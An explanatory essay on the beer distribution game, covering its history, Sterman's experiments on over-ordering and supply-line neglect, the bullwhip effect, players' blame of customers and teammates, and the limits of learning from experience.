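# The beer distribution game and the supervision of interacting automated agents

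## What is the beer game, and what happens when people play it?

The beer distribution game, or beer game, is a role-playing exercise in which four people run a simple supply chain for beer. Each player's only decision each week is how much to order, and the four work together to keep their brewery's costs down. Management teachers have used versions of the game since the late 1950s to show how people who each look after their own part of a system can produce shortages and gluts that none of them wanted. Researchers have used it in experiments, at first with students and executives and more recently with software, because they can watch several decision makers destabilise one another under rules that fit on a page.

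The chain has four stages (often called "echelons" in the literature): a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Beer moves down the chain to the customer and orders move up it, so "upstream" means towards the factory. The retailer sells to customers from its stock and reorders from the wholesaler, who reorders from the distributor, who reorders from the factory, which brews the beer. In the classic version, the players sit along a board on which chips or pennies stand for cases of beer and slips of paper carry the orders. A deck of cards determines customer demand.

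Martinez-Moyano (2024), in *History of the Beer Game*, gives the steps of a week as players follow them today. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. Take in the beer that has arrived, and move the beer still in transit one box closer.
2. Look at the incoming order and ship it, together with anything still owed from earlier weeks. If stock runs short, ship what there is and carry the rest over as backlog.
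3. Write down the stock or backlog.
4. Move the order slips one box along. The factory starts to brew what it requested last week.
5. Decide how much to order, and place the slip face down.

Only the last step involves a choice, and delays make that choice hard. An order slip spends time in the mail before the supplier can act on it, and the beer then spends two weeks in the shipping boxes. Every stage except the factory therefore waits at least four weeks between ordering and receiving beer. The wait is longer if the supplier has run out, because it can't ship anything until more beer arrives from further upstream. The factory brews its own beer, which takes three weeks.

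A player's supply line is everything the player has ordered but not yet received: the order slips in the mail, the cases the supplier owes and the beer in transit. At the start of a game, four cases a week flow through every stage. A retailer then has 12 cases in stock and 16 in the supply line, so more than half of the beer that matters to the ordering decision has yet to arrive.

Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week and each case of backlog costs $1.00 a week, so a good player keeps as little stock as possible without running up a backlog. A team's total cost is the sum across its four stages. Every player puts a dollar into a kitty, and the team with the lowest total wins it. Players may not talk to each other about what they are doing. Only the retailer turns over the cards and sees what customers want. The other players see only the orders from the neighboring stage, after a delay.

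### Origins

The problem behind the game came from General Electric's household appliance plant in Kentucky. In 1956–57 people at the company told Jay Forrester, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that the plant would work three shifts, seven days a week, and two or three years later lay off half its workforce. They blamed the business cycle. In a notebook, Forrester gave each week a line with columns for employees, production, stock and backlog, and worked out each week's production by hand from the previous week's figures. The swings appeared in his calculations even when market demand was constant. Forrester recalled this in 2005, almost fifty years later, though Martinez-Moyano could date most of what followed from memos in the MIT archive.

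MIT ran a three-stage version of the simulation as a class exercise in a summer course in 1958. A four-stage version much like today's followed in 1960. Early players only had to keep their stock steady, until an instructor introduced costs in 1969 and asked players to minimise them. A version with beer as the product appeared in 1973; other versions used appliances or books. John Sterman, also of MIT, gave the game its present name in 1984.

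### Sterman's experiment

A few years later, Sterman used the classroom exercise as a source of data. He circulated the results in a working paper, *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), which *Management Science* published in 1989.

Every game began in equilibrium, with 12 cases in stock at each stage, four in every shipping box and a "4" on every order slip. For the first few weeks, all players had to order four cases so that they could learn the mechanics. In week 5, customer demand rose without warning from four to eight cases a week and stayed there until the end. Nothing else disturbed the chain. Sterman notes in *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (2015) that the game has no machine breakdowns, strikes, capacity limits or price changes. He told the players they would play 50 weeks but stopped them after about 36, so that nobody could adjust their orders to the approaching end.

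After the step in customer demand, the retailer ships eight cases a week but still receives four, because that is what the retailer ordered earlier. Stock falls from 12 to 8 in week 5, to 4 in week 6 and to nothing in week 7, and in week 8 the retailer owes customers four cases. Beer ordered in week 5 arrives in week 9, so a retailer who orders exactly eight from week 5 onwards stays four cases behind for good, at a cost of $4 a week. Catching up requires ordering somewhat more than eight for a while, but the players ordered much more than that.

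Sterman collected 48 games with 192 players over four years. The players kept records by hand and made mistakes, so he checked each game against a computer model and threw out those with errors of more than a few cases a week for more than a few weeks. This left 11 games with 44 players, who were undergraduate, master's and doctoral students at MIT's business school, executives on short courses, and senior executives of a large computer firm.

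Discarding three quarters of the games seems to have tilted the sample slightly towards people who understood the game, because Sterman found a "slight tendency" for the wildest and most expensive games to contain the most bookkeeping errors. If anything, then, the averages understate how badly a typical team does. Eleven games is also a small sample, and the 44 players are not 44 independent cases, since one player's orders are the next player's demand.

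### What the teams did

The average team ran up costs of $2,028. Sterman could not calculate the lowest possible cost as a benchmark because the equations describing the chain are too complex to solve. Instead, he simulated a team in which all four players follow the same simple ordering rule, using only the information a real player has, and searched for the settings of the rule that gave the lowest cost. The simulated team's costs were $204, about a tenth of the real teams' average.

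A cleverer policy than the simple rule might cost even less than $204, which would raise this ratio and make the players look worse. But Sterman chose the rule's settings by their cost in this same game, with its step in demand in week 5, and first-time players don't have that hindsight. A cruder yardstick is the cost of keeping the opening stock for the whole game, had demand allowed it. Twelve cases at each of four stages cost $24 a week, or $864 over 36 weeks, and the average team paid more than twice that. The sample is large enough to support the basic finding. Sterman's t-statistic of 8.7 for the gap between the players and the simple rule implies a standard error of about $210 on the team average.

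The games also resembled each other. The retailer's stock fell first, then the wholesaler's, the distributor's and the factory's. Players ordered more as their stock fell, and most slid into backlog anyway, with the worst of it generally between weeks 20 and 25. Then the beer they had ordered came in. Stock shot past its starting level, peaking between weeks 25 and 30, and orders collapsed. The averages that Sterman reports for the 11 games show how the disturbance changed on its way up the chain:

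| | Highest weekly order (cases) | Variance of orders | Week of highest order | Deepest backlog (cases) | Highest stock (cases) | Cost | Benchmark cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 1.6 | 5 | – | – | – | – |
| Retailer | 15 | 13 | 16 | 25 | 20 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 23 | 16 | 46 | 41 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | 45 | 21 | 45 | 49 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | 72 | 20 | 23 | 50 | $380 | $54 |

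Sterman describes the pattern with three terms, which the literature on the game has kept.

**Oscillation** means that orders and stock swing above and below the level where they could settle. The average period in these games was 21 weeks, which matches the average time the stages took to return to their starting stock. That time ranged from 24 weeks for the retailer to 16 for the factory. Play ended around week 36, about one and a half periods after the step in customer demand in week 5, so the experiment documents one very large swing and the start of another, but not how long the swings would have continued. Customer demand did not oscillate, so the players' own orders produced the cycle.

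**Amplification** means that the swing in orders gets larger from one stage to the next upstream. Sterman measures it by how far factory orders moved from their starting point, divided by how far customer orders moved:

(32 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 7, or 700%.

Other measures of amplification give different figures. In 2015 Sterman put the average amplification from customer orders to factory production at a factor of four, without showing the calculation. Dividing the factory's peak of 32 by the new demand of 8 gives four, so he may have compared the levels and ignored the starting level. A third measure is variance, which reflects every week's order rather than only the peak. The variance of factory orders was 5.5 times that of retail orders (72 against 13).

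Economists and operations researchers now use the term "bullwhip effect" for the growth of order variability from one stage to the next upstream. *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) uses the term for what happens in experiments of this kind.

In proportional terms, variance grows most at the retailer, whose orders have about eight times the variance of customer demand. Each later stage multiplies the variance by between 1.6 and 2. The retailer's increase is so large partly because customer demand, a single step from four to eight cases a week, has very little variance. Even so, the retailer, the only player who could see that demand had settled at eight, ordered, on average, as many as 15 cases in a week.

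**Phase lag** means that orders peak later upstream. Customer demand reached its new level in week 5, retailers' orders peaked in week 16 on average, and factory orders peaked in week 20. But the lag did not grow at every stage. Wholesalers' orders peaked in the same week as retailers', and factories' orders peaked a week before distributors'. Sterman suspects that this happened because players looked at the rest of the board, which is open to view. A factory player who sees the distributor's stock vanish can guess that a large order is coming before the slip arrives. Players did badly even though they could see more than the ban on talking implies.

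The factory placed the largest orders, but its costs were about as low as the retailer's. The two middle stages, the wholesaler and distributor, had the highest costs. This is because the factory always gets its beer after three weeks, so it can correct a shortage faster and more reliably than the middle stages, whose deliveries depend on whether their suppliers have beer to ship.

Oscillation, amplification and phase lag also appear in real industries. In US data from 1950 to 2013, the growth rate of materials production varied about 50% more than that of consumer goods (a standard deviation of 17.6% a year against 11.7%), and Sterman reports that oil and gas drilling fluctuates about three times as much as oil and gas production. These figures don't show the cause, since real firms also face price changes, capacity limits and rivals competing for the same supplies. The game has none of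 these, and the swings still occur. Sterman attributes them mainly to players paying too little attention to their supply lines, though most players blamed the customers when he asked them afterwards.

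## Why do players order far more than they need?

Sterman explains the over-ordering with a rule of thumb, which he wrote as an equation. He claims that players order as if they were following the rule, though not that they do the sums. He also claims that the settings that best fit a player's orders show where that player goes wrong.

### The ordering rule

If a player's stock is already where it should be, the player only has to replace the beer that goes out. The order then equals expected demand, meaning the player's guess at the next order to come in. Sterman assumes that players update this guess by moving it part of the way towards the latest order they received:

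expected demand = θ × latest order + (1 − θ) × previous expected demand

A player with θ = 0 never changes the guess. A player with θ = 1 expects the latest order to repeat.

Replacing what goes out keeps stock constant but never repairs a shortage, which is why a retailer who orders exactly eight cases from week 5 onwards stays four cases behind. So the rule adds a correction for the gap between the stock the player wants and the stock the player has:

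order = expected demand + α × (target stock − stock)

"Stock" here means beer on hand minus backlog, so it goes negative when a player owes beer. The adjustment rate α is the fraction of the gap that the player orders each week, so a player orders the whole gap at once if α = 1 and a quarter of it if α = 0.25.

For some tasks, it is enough to check the current state, act on it, and check again. In Sterman's example, a person hammering a nail checks whether it sticks out, hits it if it does, and checks again. Every blow takes effect before the next check, so nobody following this routine hits the nail too often. Sterman then applies the same routine to a restaurant, where a hungry diner orders a meal, is still hungry when the waiter next passes, and orders another. The diner stops only when the first meal arrives, and by then the kitchen is preparing several more.

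The diner's mistake is to leave out the meals already on order. Sterman's full rule includes them:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × supply line)

If the result is below zero, the player orders nothing. The supply-line weight β is the fraction of the supply line that the player takes into account. At β = 1 a case on order counts as much as a case in the stockroom. At β = 0 the player is the diner, who forgets each order until it arrives. (The target in this version is the stock the player wants on hand plus β times the supply line the player wants on order.)

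### How players set α and β

Sterman fitted the rule separately to each of his 44 players, searching a grid for the four settings that best reproduced the player's actual orders. On average, the rule explained 71% of the variance in a player's orders. It explained less than half for only six players, with a low of 10%.

A rule with four adjustable settings has a lot of room to fit about 36 weekly orders, so a good fit alone doesn't prove much. As a harder test, Sterman put each team's fitted settings into a simulation of the game and ran it from the start without feeding in the real players' orders. The simulated costs followed the real ones loosely (R² = 0.40) and were about 5% lower on average. Sterman attributes the 5% to real players changing their orders erratically from week to week, which the rule doesn't do. On that explanation, the systematic part of the players' behavior accounts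 for nearly all of the excess cost.

The average settings were a long way from those that gave the lowest cost in Sterman's simulations:

| Setting | Average player | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment rate α | 0.26 | 1 |
| Supply-line weight β | 0.34 | 1 |
| Forecast updating θ | 0.36 | 0 |
| Target (cases) | 17 | 28 (factory: 20) |

On average, players took about a third of the supply line into account (β = 0.34). Only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds of it, and nine ignored it completely (β = 0). Another four had an α of zero, which means they didn't respond to the gap, so β has no meaning for them and the average excludes them.

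Players also seem to have aimed for too little beer on order. Sterman compared targets across players and estimated that they wanted about 14 cases in stock, close to the 12 they started with, and about eight in the supply line. But a stage that waits four weeks for its beer needs 16 cases on order to receive four a week, and 32 to receive eight. Sterman's estimates are loose, since the comparison explains only 9% of the differences between players' targets.

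The best combination is α = 1 and β = 1 because a player who counts every case on order can safely order the whole shortfall at once, knowing that next week's calculation will include that order. If the player also keeps the forecast fixed, then after one initial correction each week's order equals the order that came in, and the stage passes demand on unchanged. The worst combination is α = 1 and β = 0, where the player corrects the whole gap every week and forgets what is on order.

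The other figures in the right-hand column suit this particular game. With θ = 0, the forecast stays permanently at four cases, and the target of 28 makes up the difference when demand settles at eight. A different change in demand would require a different target. The figures also assume that all players on a team share the same α and β. Edali and Yasarcan, in *Results of a Beer Game Experiment*, dropped that assumption in simulations over a much longer horizon. The textbook values of α = β = 1 are good advice for a team, but their results don't support them for a sensible player whose partners manage their stock badly.

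### A shortage of 12 cases

The effect of β is easiest to see at a single stage. Suppose that stock is 12 cases below target, demand is steady, and beer arrives three weeks after the player orders it, as at the factory. The player keeps replacing the beer that goes out, so we only need to follow the extra orders. The table shows stock relative to target, and the extra order that the rule gives, for three players:

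| Week | Stock (α = 1, β = 0) | Extra order | Stock (α = 1, β = 1) | Extra order | Stock (α = 0.26, β = 0.34) | Extra order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 | 12 | −12 | 12 | −12 | 3.1 |
| 2 | −12 | 12 | −12 | 0 | −12 | 2.8 |
| 3 | −12 | 12 | −12 | 0 | −12 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 | +12 | cut | 0 | 0 | −6.0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | +24 | cut | 0 | 0 | −3.4 | 0.6 |

With β = 0 the player orders 12 extra cases three times, because the shortage looks the same each week until the first delivery. That makes 36 cases for a shortage of 12, and stock ends up 24 above target. With β = 1 the player orders 12 cases once and then waits.

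The player with β = 0 doesn't settle down afterwards either, even though nothing outside the stage has changed since week 1. In week 5 stock is above target and the player cuts orders, but the cut takes three weeks to affect stock, so the player cuts for too long and runs short again. If demand is four cases a week, the player can cut orders by at most four, and stock ends up cycling forever between 16 cases above target and eight below, once every 11 weeks.

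With the average settings, stock climbs slowly, reaches the target around week 9 and overshoots it by only half a case, so a typical player on their own would do reasonably well. This is mostly because α is low. A player who orders a quarter of the gap each week can't order it several times over before the first delivery arrives, so stock would overshoot by only about two cases even if the player ignored the supply line completely. But the low α also makes the shortage last longer. In week 6 the typical player is still more than three cases short, while the player with α = β = 1 has been on target since week 4.

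### Two factories

Real players who combined a high α with a low β did about as badly as the arithmetic suggests. Sterman's example is the factory player of a team called Grizzly, with α = 0.65 and β = 0. In the middle of the game, the distributor's orders rose from four cases a week to 20, which emptied the factory's stock and created a backlog. The player ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall three weeks in a row before any of the new beer arrived. Factory orders reached 50 cases in weeks 18 and 19, when the backlog was largest, and beer kept arriving long after the shortage had ended, raising stock to 69 cases. By then the distributor also had too much beer and was ordering an average of only five cases a week, so the factory had almost 14 weeks' supply and no way to get rid of it sooner. Incoming orders had risen by 16 cases and the player's own orders by 46, an amplification of 290%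 by Sterman's measure.

The factory player of the Suds team had a more difficult distributor, whose orders peaked at 50 cases in week 20. But this player had an α of 0.35 and a β of 1.05, and so took the whole supply line into account. The player's orders peaked and began to fall while the backlog was still growing, because the player could see that enough beer was already on its way. The factory's orders rose by only 85% as much as the distributor's, so the player damped the disturbance.

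The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of β, because the Suds player also had a lower α, which is stabilizing too. It does show that the factory's position in the chain doesn't force its player to amplify. It also shows how little one good player can do for the team, since the Suds factory player could do nothing about the distributor's orders of 50 cases.

Sterman illustrates the same mistake in his later chapter with a factory player who has α = 0.80 and β = 0. These settings match another factory in the original table, from a team called Heineken2, so the player is probably not Grizzly with revised figures.

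### What coupling adds

A typical player barely overshoots alone, but teams of typical players swing wildly. Sterman simulated a team in which all four players had the average settings, added some random variation to their orders, and printed the result among graphs of real games as a puzzle for the reader. The simulated team oscillates like the real ones. Random variation can't be the main reason for the swings, because the earlier simulations used each player's fitted settings without it and still produced about 95% of the real costs.

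The worked example keeps the delivery delay fixed, but in the game customers wait longer when their supplier runs out. The longer wait makes a big difference to a player who counts only a third of the supply line. With the average settings and a shortage of 12 cases, the overshoot is half a case if deliveries always take three weeks, two cases if they take four weeks, and nearly eight cases if they take eight weeks. The players cause the longer wait themselves, because their extra orders empty the supplier's stockroom.

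The example also assumes steady demand, which only the retailer faces in the game. When the retailer orders extra to rebuild stock, the wholesaler receives a single number and can't tell how much of it is customer demand and how much is a one-off correction. The wholesaler raises its forecast, finds its stock falling, and adds its own correction to the order. The distributor then receives both corrections as demand. When the retailer's beer later arrives, the retailer cuts its orders sharply, and the wholesaler is left with a large supply line ordered to meet demand that no longer exists.

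*Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) used a single-player game to separate these effects from the rule itself. Each of 49 players ran a simulated industry that makes capital equipment. The players included MIT students, economists, and business executives with experience of investment decisions. The industry sells machines to makers of consumer goods and orders the machines it needs from itself. In each of 36 turns, each representing two years, the player decided how many machines to order. The aim was to keep production capacity as close as possible to demand, and the score was the average gap between them.

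As in the beer game, demand changed only once, when the consumer goods makers raised their orders from 450 units to 500 in the third turn. The best possible response gives a score of 19 and settles after five turns. The players' average score was 591, or 432 without one extreme case, and only four of the 49 players settled before the end of the game. In a game that Sterman calls typical, the player responded to a 10% rise in demand by building more than three times the original capacity.

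Players had no partners to misjudge here, but their orders created a feedback loop. A player who was short of machines ordered more, which added to the orders the industry had to fill. Everyone's machines, including the player's own, then took longer to arrive, and the shortage got worse. When capacity caught up, the backlog vanished and demand fell sharply.

A version of the ordering rule, with one adjustment rate for the capital stock and another for the supply line, explained 85% of the variance in the players' orders. Sterman then ran this rule in the simulated industry with the average rates (0.55 and 0.40), and it produced large cycles like the players' own. When he removed the effect of the player's orders on demand and delivery times, the same rule and rates brought capacity to its new level without oscillation. The rule is reasonable for a small firm whose orders don't affect its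 market, but it becomes unstable when orders feed back into demand and delivery times.

No value of β is therefore safe in itself, because how much of the supply line a player can neglect without harm depends on how the player's orders affect everyone else.

*A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989) varied this feedback directly. Each decision in the task changed both the stock that the player was trying to control and the disturbance acting on it. Players did worse as their effect on the disturbance became stronger, whether it worked with them or against them, which fits Sterman's account. But Diehl could not show that the length of the delay made any difference, although delay matters a great deal in the arithmetic above. This was an early report on an ongoing study, so the effect may have been too small for him to detect. *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic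 Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) later varied feedback strength and delay over more levels in a stock-management game. Sterman counts that experiment among several in which people neglected delays and gave the supply line too little weight.

### Do players really ignore the supply line?

Sterman's estimates of β rest on an assumption that could make players look more forgetful than they are. He treated each player's desired supply line as constant, because players can't observe the current delivery delay. But a sensible player wants more beer on order when demand doubles or the supplier falls behind, and the actual supply line also grows at those times. Under the fitted rule, deliberate growth looks the same as a failure to cut back orders, so it lowers the estimate of β.

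The capital investment experiment is less open to this objection. Sterman's equations for that experiment make the desired supply line rise when deliveries slow down, yet many players still gave the supply line little weight. The estimated supply line adjustment rate was zero, or not statistically different from zero, for 27 of the 49 players.

The same experiment is also good evidence on whether players neglect the supply line because they can't see it. In the board version of the beer game, a player's supply line is scattered across the board, and a player in a hurry might not add it up. In the investment experiment, the computer always displayed the supply line as a number on the screen, and players could take as long as they liked. Sterman says that many later experiments also displayed the supply line prominently, and people ignored it anyway. He thinks this is because stock on hand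 determines a player's costs and is right in front of them, while beer on order costs nothing until it arrives.

"Ignored" is too strong for some of these players, though. A rate that isn't statistically different from zero could still be substantial if the data don't allow a precise estimate. In the investment experiment, the average rate for the supply line was 0.40, not far below the 0.55 for the capital stock, although individual rates ranged from zero to 4.44 and a few very high ones may account for much of the average. The evidence suggests that many people neglect the supply line entirely or nearly so, while a minority take full account of it. The Suds factory player in Sterman's own data, for example, took it into account.

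Researchers who re-estimated the rule with other beer games also found that players neglect the supply line. In *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply Chains*, Oliva and Gonçalves analyzed 25 games together instead of fitting each player separately. They found stronger neglect than earlier studies had, with no significant effect of the supply line on orders at any stage except the factory. Their results suggest that Sterman's average β of 0.34 is too high. The factory exception is puzzling, because factory players in Sterman's data don't give the supply line unusual weight. The ten whose β he could estimate average about 0.25, and four of them have a β of zero. I therefore trust the general finding of neglect more than either study's figure for a particular stage.

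In *When Less Leads to More*, Dogan and Sterman fitted the 1989 rule to games in which customer demand was constant and every player knew it. Orders still oscillated and grew upstream.

People tend to correct a shortage too little in a pencil-and-paper exercise, whereas in the game they correct the same shortage several times. The exercise, by Booth Sweeney and Sterman, describes a firm whose orders rise by 10%, from 10,000 to 11,000 units a week, and which needs four weeks to change its production. Inventory falls by 4,000 units during those weeks, so production later has to exceed orders by a total of 4,000 units to restore it. Sterman reports that only 44% of 225 graduate students and executives at MIT drew production rising above orders. Most drew it rising only to the new level of orders, which would leave inventory permanently too low. Both mistakes come from losing track of what has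 gone in and out of a stock, but a player in the game sees the shortage again every week and has another chance to order.

Sterman doesn't find it credible that managers in real firms forget what they have on order. He thinks the neglect arises when many firms share a market. For example, each property developer knows about its own buildings under construction but may not know how many its competitors have started, and they all respond to the same high rents. Every firm can then account fully for its own orders (β = 1) while the industry as a whole behaves as if β were close to zero. Sterman offered this as a hypothesis in 1987 and called for studies of what firms know about the supply line and how much they trust that information.

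## Whom do players blame, and what does that do to their learning?

Most players blame the customers. When a game ends, Sterman asks the players to sketch what they think customer demand looked like. Only the retailers have seen the cards, so the others have to guess. Most of them draw a wave that climbs from four cases a week to a peak of 12 to 40, then falls to between zero and 12. Factory and distributor players tend to draw the largest waves and wholesalers smaller ones. Actual demand was roughly constant apart from a single step in week 5, but only a few players draw it that way.

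The players' explanations match their drawings. They say that customers wanted more beer, so they ordered more, and then customers stopped buying just as the beer began to arrive. Many say they felt helpless. When Sterman reveals the real demand, many are shocked and some refuse to believe it. Few suggest that their own orders caused the swings, and fewer still mention the delays. Sterman calls this an "open-loop" explanation because it attributes the swings to outside events and leaves out the feedback from the player's own decisions.

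### What the drawings can show

The drawings look a lot like the orders each player received. Orders grew at each stage up the chain, so players who copied their incoming orders would draw larger waves the further upstream they sat, as the real players did. Their mistake would be to assume that everyone between them and the customer had passed demand on unchanged. Players also know that demand outside the game fluctuates, so a wave is a plausible guess.

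A player who wrongly draws customer demand as oscillating can still believe that they over-ordered, so what players said in the discussion is better evidence of whom they blamed. Sterman reports these comments using words like "most" and "few", without counts. Being asked to draw customer demand may also have led players to think about customers before they explained what went wrong.

The debriefing had no control group either. A stricter test could give some teams a deck in which demand really oscillates, or ask players to divide responsibility between customers, teammates and themselves before they see the deck. Without such a comparison, it's hard to say how much of the blame is excuse-making and how much is an honest inference from misleading orders.

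Teachers evidently see the same reaction often. The System Dynamics Society's debriefing guide, which Martinez-Moyano reproduces, includes a step in which the facilitator explains that players assume the customer caused the problem because most people look outside themselves for causes. A facilitator who follows this guide expects to hear players blame the customer, and may notice those players more than the others.

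### Blaming teammates

Players are also said to blame each other, but the evidence for this is weaker. Sterman's debriefing evidence is about blaming customers, and the claim about teammates comes largely from teaching accounts. The best known of these is the beer game chapter in Peter Senge's management book *The Fifth Discipline* (1990). A summary of the chapter on the Management And Accounting Web includes the lesson that people don't understand how their actions affect others and so "tend to blame each other".

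In Senge's story, a wholesaler and a brewery's marketing manager believe that demand surged and then fell. The retailer tells them that it rose from four cases to eight and stayed there, and that he kept ordering more because the beer he had ordered didn't come. The story shows how blame could arise, but not how often it does. MIT News draws a related lesson for managers from a class Nelson Repenning taught to executives, namely that it is futile to blame employees for problems beyond their control.

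Players have more reason to blame teammates than customers, because teammates' orders do swing. The factory player on the Suds team, for example, could fairly have complained about the distributor. But most players who complain about a neighbor have also made that neighbor's job harder. Retailers are the clearest case. They can see that demand is flat, so they may blame the wholesaler's late deliveries, but their own over-ordering helped empty the wholesaler's stockroom.

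The usual moral of the game, that "structure produces behavior", can give players another excuse. Martinez-Moyano reports Senge's worry that players will conclude the result was not their fault. That would also be wrong, because players in the same position can behave very differently, as the factory players of Grizzly and Suds did.

### Why players don't see their own part

A player's decisions affect the orders they receive, but only after a delay and through someone else's choices. Suppose the factory brews too little. The beer takes three weeks to brew and another two to reach the distributor, who then orders more to make up for the shortfall. That order takes a week to arrive. About six weeks after the decision, the factory player sees a larger order, which looks exactly like growing demand.

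The same thing happens in reverse when the factory brews too much. The extra beer clears the distributor's backlog and fills its stockroom, so the distributor cuts its orders. The factory player sees demand collapse just as plenty of beer becomes available. To see their own part in this, the player would have to connect the collapse to a decision they made weeks earlier and know how the distributor responds to late beer. Sterman finds that players instead look for a cause close to the effect in time and space, and the latest order slip is an obvious one.

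In his later chapter, Sterman compares this with a shower at home. People learn where to set the tap because the water responds within seconds and nobody else could have caused the change. But he suspects that childhood teaches people to keep asking for things that are already on their way. His two-year-old son kept asking for juice while Sterman was pouring it, but got only one cup because Sterman kept track of the order. A supplier in the beer game, however, ships every case the player asks for.

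### Why players ask for better forecasts

When Sterman asks players how they could do better, many say they need better forecasts of customer demand. He accepts that better forecasts would probably help, but argues that even a perfect forecast won't stop someone who ignores the supply line from over-ordering.

A single stage is enough to check this. Suppose that customer demand rises from four cases to eight in week 5, the player knows immediately that it will stay there, and the supplier always has beer. The player wants 12 cases in stock. Each week they order enough to cover demand and the whole shortfall, ignoring beer already on order. Beer takes four weeks to arrive, so the player owes four cases by week 8 whatever they order. They order 12, 16, 20 and 24 cases in weeks 5 to 8, then 20 and 12 as the first deliveries arrive. These six orders exceed demand by 56 cases, when 16 extra would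 have been enough, and by week 14 the player has 52 cases in stock.

A player who has the same forecast but counts every case on order would order 24 cases in week 5 and eight a week from then on, and would have 12 cases in stock again by week 9.

The forecast of Sterman's benchmark team never rose above four cases, but with a stock target that allowed for this, the team did far better than the real teams. In Dogan and Sterman's games, orders oscillated even though every player knew that demand was constant.

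The forecast that players ask for also doesn't match the orders they have to fill. A perfect forecast of customer demand would be flat at eight cases, but the retailer's orders to the wholesaler aren't flat. To predict those orders, the wholesaler would need to know how the retailer responds to shortages, including ones the wholesaler caused.

Sterman concludes that seeing the result of a decision may not be enough to learn from it. Players can tell from a high cost that something went wrong, but those who blame the customers will work on their forecasts instead of their ordering rule. If the next game also goes badly, they can always conclude that the forecast still wasn't good enough.

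### Managers who blame their staff

Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, studied a similar mistake in a real firm. They held 64 interviews with 56 people at a US carmaker's electronics division and checked their accounts against archives and their own observations. The division had tried to improve two processes under the same general manager. One program cut the average time to manufacture a product from about 15 days to less than one between 1988 and 1995. The other, meant to speed up product development, missed most of its aims.

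The leaders of the product development program blamed its failure on undisciplined engineers. One chief engineer said that a lot of engineers had seen the program as a way to get fancy tools and had no interest in the process. The engineers mostly thought the new process was a good one but said they had no time to follow it. They had to document their designs and keep detailed work plans on top of their existing work, and above all they could not miss a launch date.

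Other details support the engineers. In the pilot projects, their computers weren't powerful enough for the new design software, and the library of reusable designs that the process relied on was almost empty. The manufacturing program succeeded under the same general manager, so poor leadership at the top is a less likely explanation. Repenning and Sterman point instead to the delay before improvement work produces results. Halving the defects from a simple machine process often takes less than a year, but in product development it takes several years or more.

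They then explain how a manager's mistaken belief can appear to be confirmed:

1. Output falls short of the target, and the manager has to decide whether the process or the workers are at fault. Research on how people explain behavior suggests that managers tend to blame the workers.
2. The manager puts pressure on the workers, who find the time by cutting maintenance, training and improvement.
3. Output rises quickly. The manager takes this as a sign that the workers had been slacking.
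4. The neglected process gets worse, output falls short again, and the manager applies more pressure.

Players in the beer game who wrongly blame the customers have no power over them, but managers do have power over the people they blame, so they can act on the mistake. The results are encouraging at first. Repenning and Sterman argue that this can end in conflict, mistrust and rigid controls that hinder any useful change.

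The study gives better evidence of how the error could sustain itself than of how common it is. It covers one division, and the researchers chose the two programs because one had succeeded and the other had failed. People gave their explanations after they knew the outcome. The engineers, like the managers, blamed something outside their own control, though independent evidence supported the engineers' explanation.

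### Does playing again help?

Sterman's experiment can't show how blame affects learning, because it measured only a single game. A typical player went through one shortage and one glut before the game ended, with little chance to try a different response to a second shortage. The debriefing then revealed the pattern of demand. If the same people played again with the same deck and did better, they might only have remembered that demand steps up from four to eight. A fair test would need a new pattern of demand and some teams that played again without a debriefing.

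Experience of long delays at work doesn't seem to help much. *Lessons from a long-term Beer Game dataset played by natural resource managers*, by Turner, Goodman and colleagues, analyzed ten years of games from two teaching programs. Most of the teams, 56 of them, came from a ranch management institute in Texas, where the typical participant had worked for several years in agriculture or conservation. People in these fields are used to waiting, since a farmer needs at least a year to change hog production and three years to change the supply of beef. Yet the managers did at least as badly as typical players, and often worse.

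Younger players cut their orders further than older players did once they had too much stock. Long experience may make people slower to change course, but this comparison can't establish that. The younger players came mainly from an honors college in South Dakota, which supplied only nine teams, and they differed from the managers in more than age. The data are also rough because graduate students typed in the paper records about a week after play, when they could no longer ask the players about illegible entries.

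Even if costs did fall with practice, this wouldn't show that the players' explanations had changed. A player left with too much beer may order less aggressively next time, which would reduce the overshoot even if the player still ignored the supply line and blamed the customers. A player who fully understands the game may also do badly again because three teammates don't. *Overcoming the Learning Barriers of Management Flight Simulators*, a conference paper from 1994, treats performance and learning as separate for games of this kind. It found that the simulators' popularity had far outpaced testing of whether they work. Thirty years later, Martinez-Moyano singled out the debriefing as the part of the beer game that needs more work.

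*Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (1997) uses computer simulations of the production-distribution game to study the limits of learning from experience. It starts from the theory that organizations learn by gradually adjusting their decision rules after successes and failures. Simulations can test how well this process works, but they can't show what human players believe caused their losses.

Sterman expects learning to be even slower in real markets than in the game. He points out that booms and busts have persisted through decades of experience with huge sums at stake, which suggests that competition doesn't reliably remove firms that order badly. People tend to dismiss earlier crises because they think the world has changed since. They may also leave the job before the next crisis. US business cycles last about four and a half years on average, and Sterman notes that learning often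 takes longer than a decision maker's time in the job.

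## Can a chain of sensible rules amplify without anyone making a mistake?

A careful manager who counts every case on order still amplifies changes in demand, as do players who forget their supply line. An unexpected rise in demand drains stock before new goods can arrive. To rebuild its stock, a firm has to produce more than its customers buy for a while, so its suppliers see a bigger rise in orders than the firm did.

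Sterman illustrates this with a simulated manufacturer that sells 10,000 units a week, keeps four weeks' sales in stock and needs eight weeks to make each unit. Customer orders rise by 20%, to 12,000 a week, and stay there. About four weeks later, production starts peak at over 42% above their original rate, more than twice the percentage rise in orders. Stock keeps falling for more than six weeks because the production delay keeps output below shipments.

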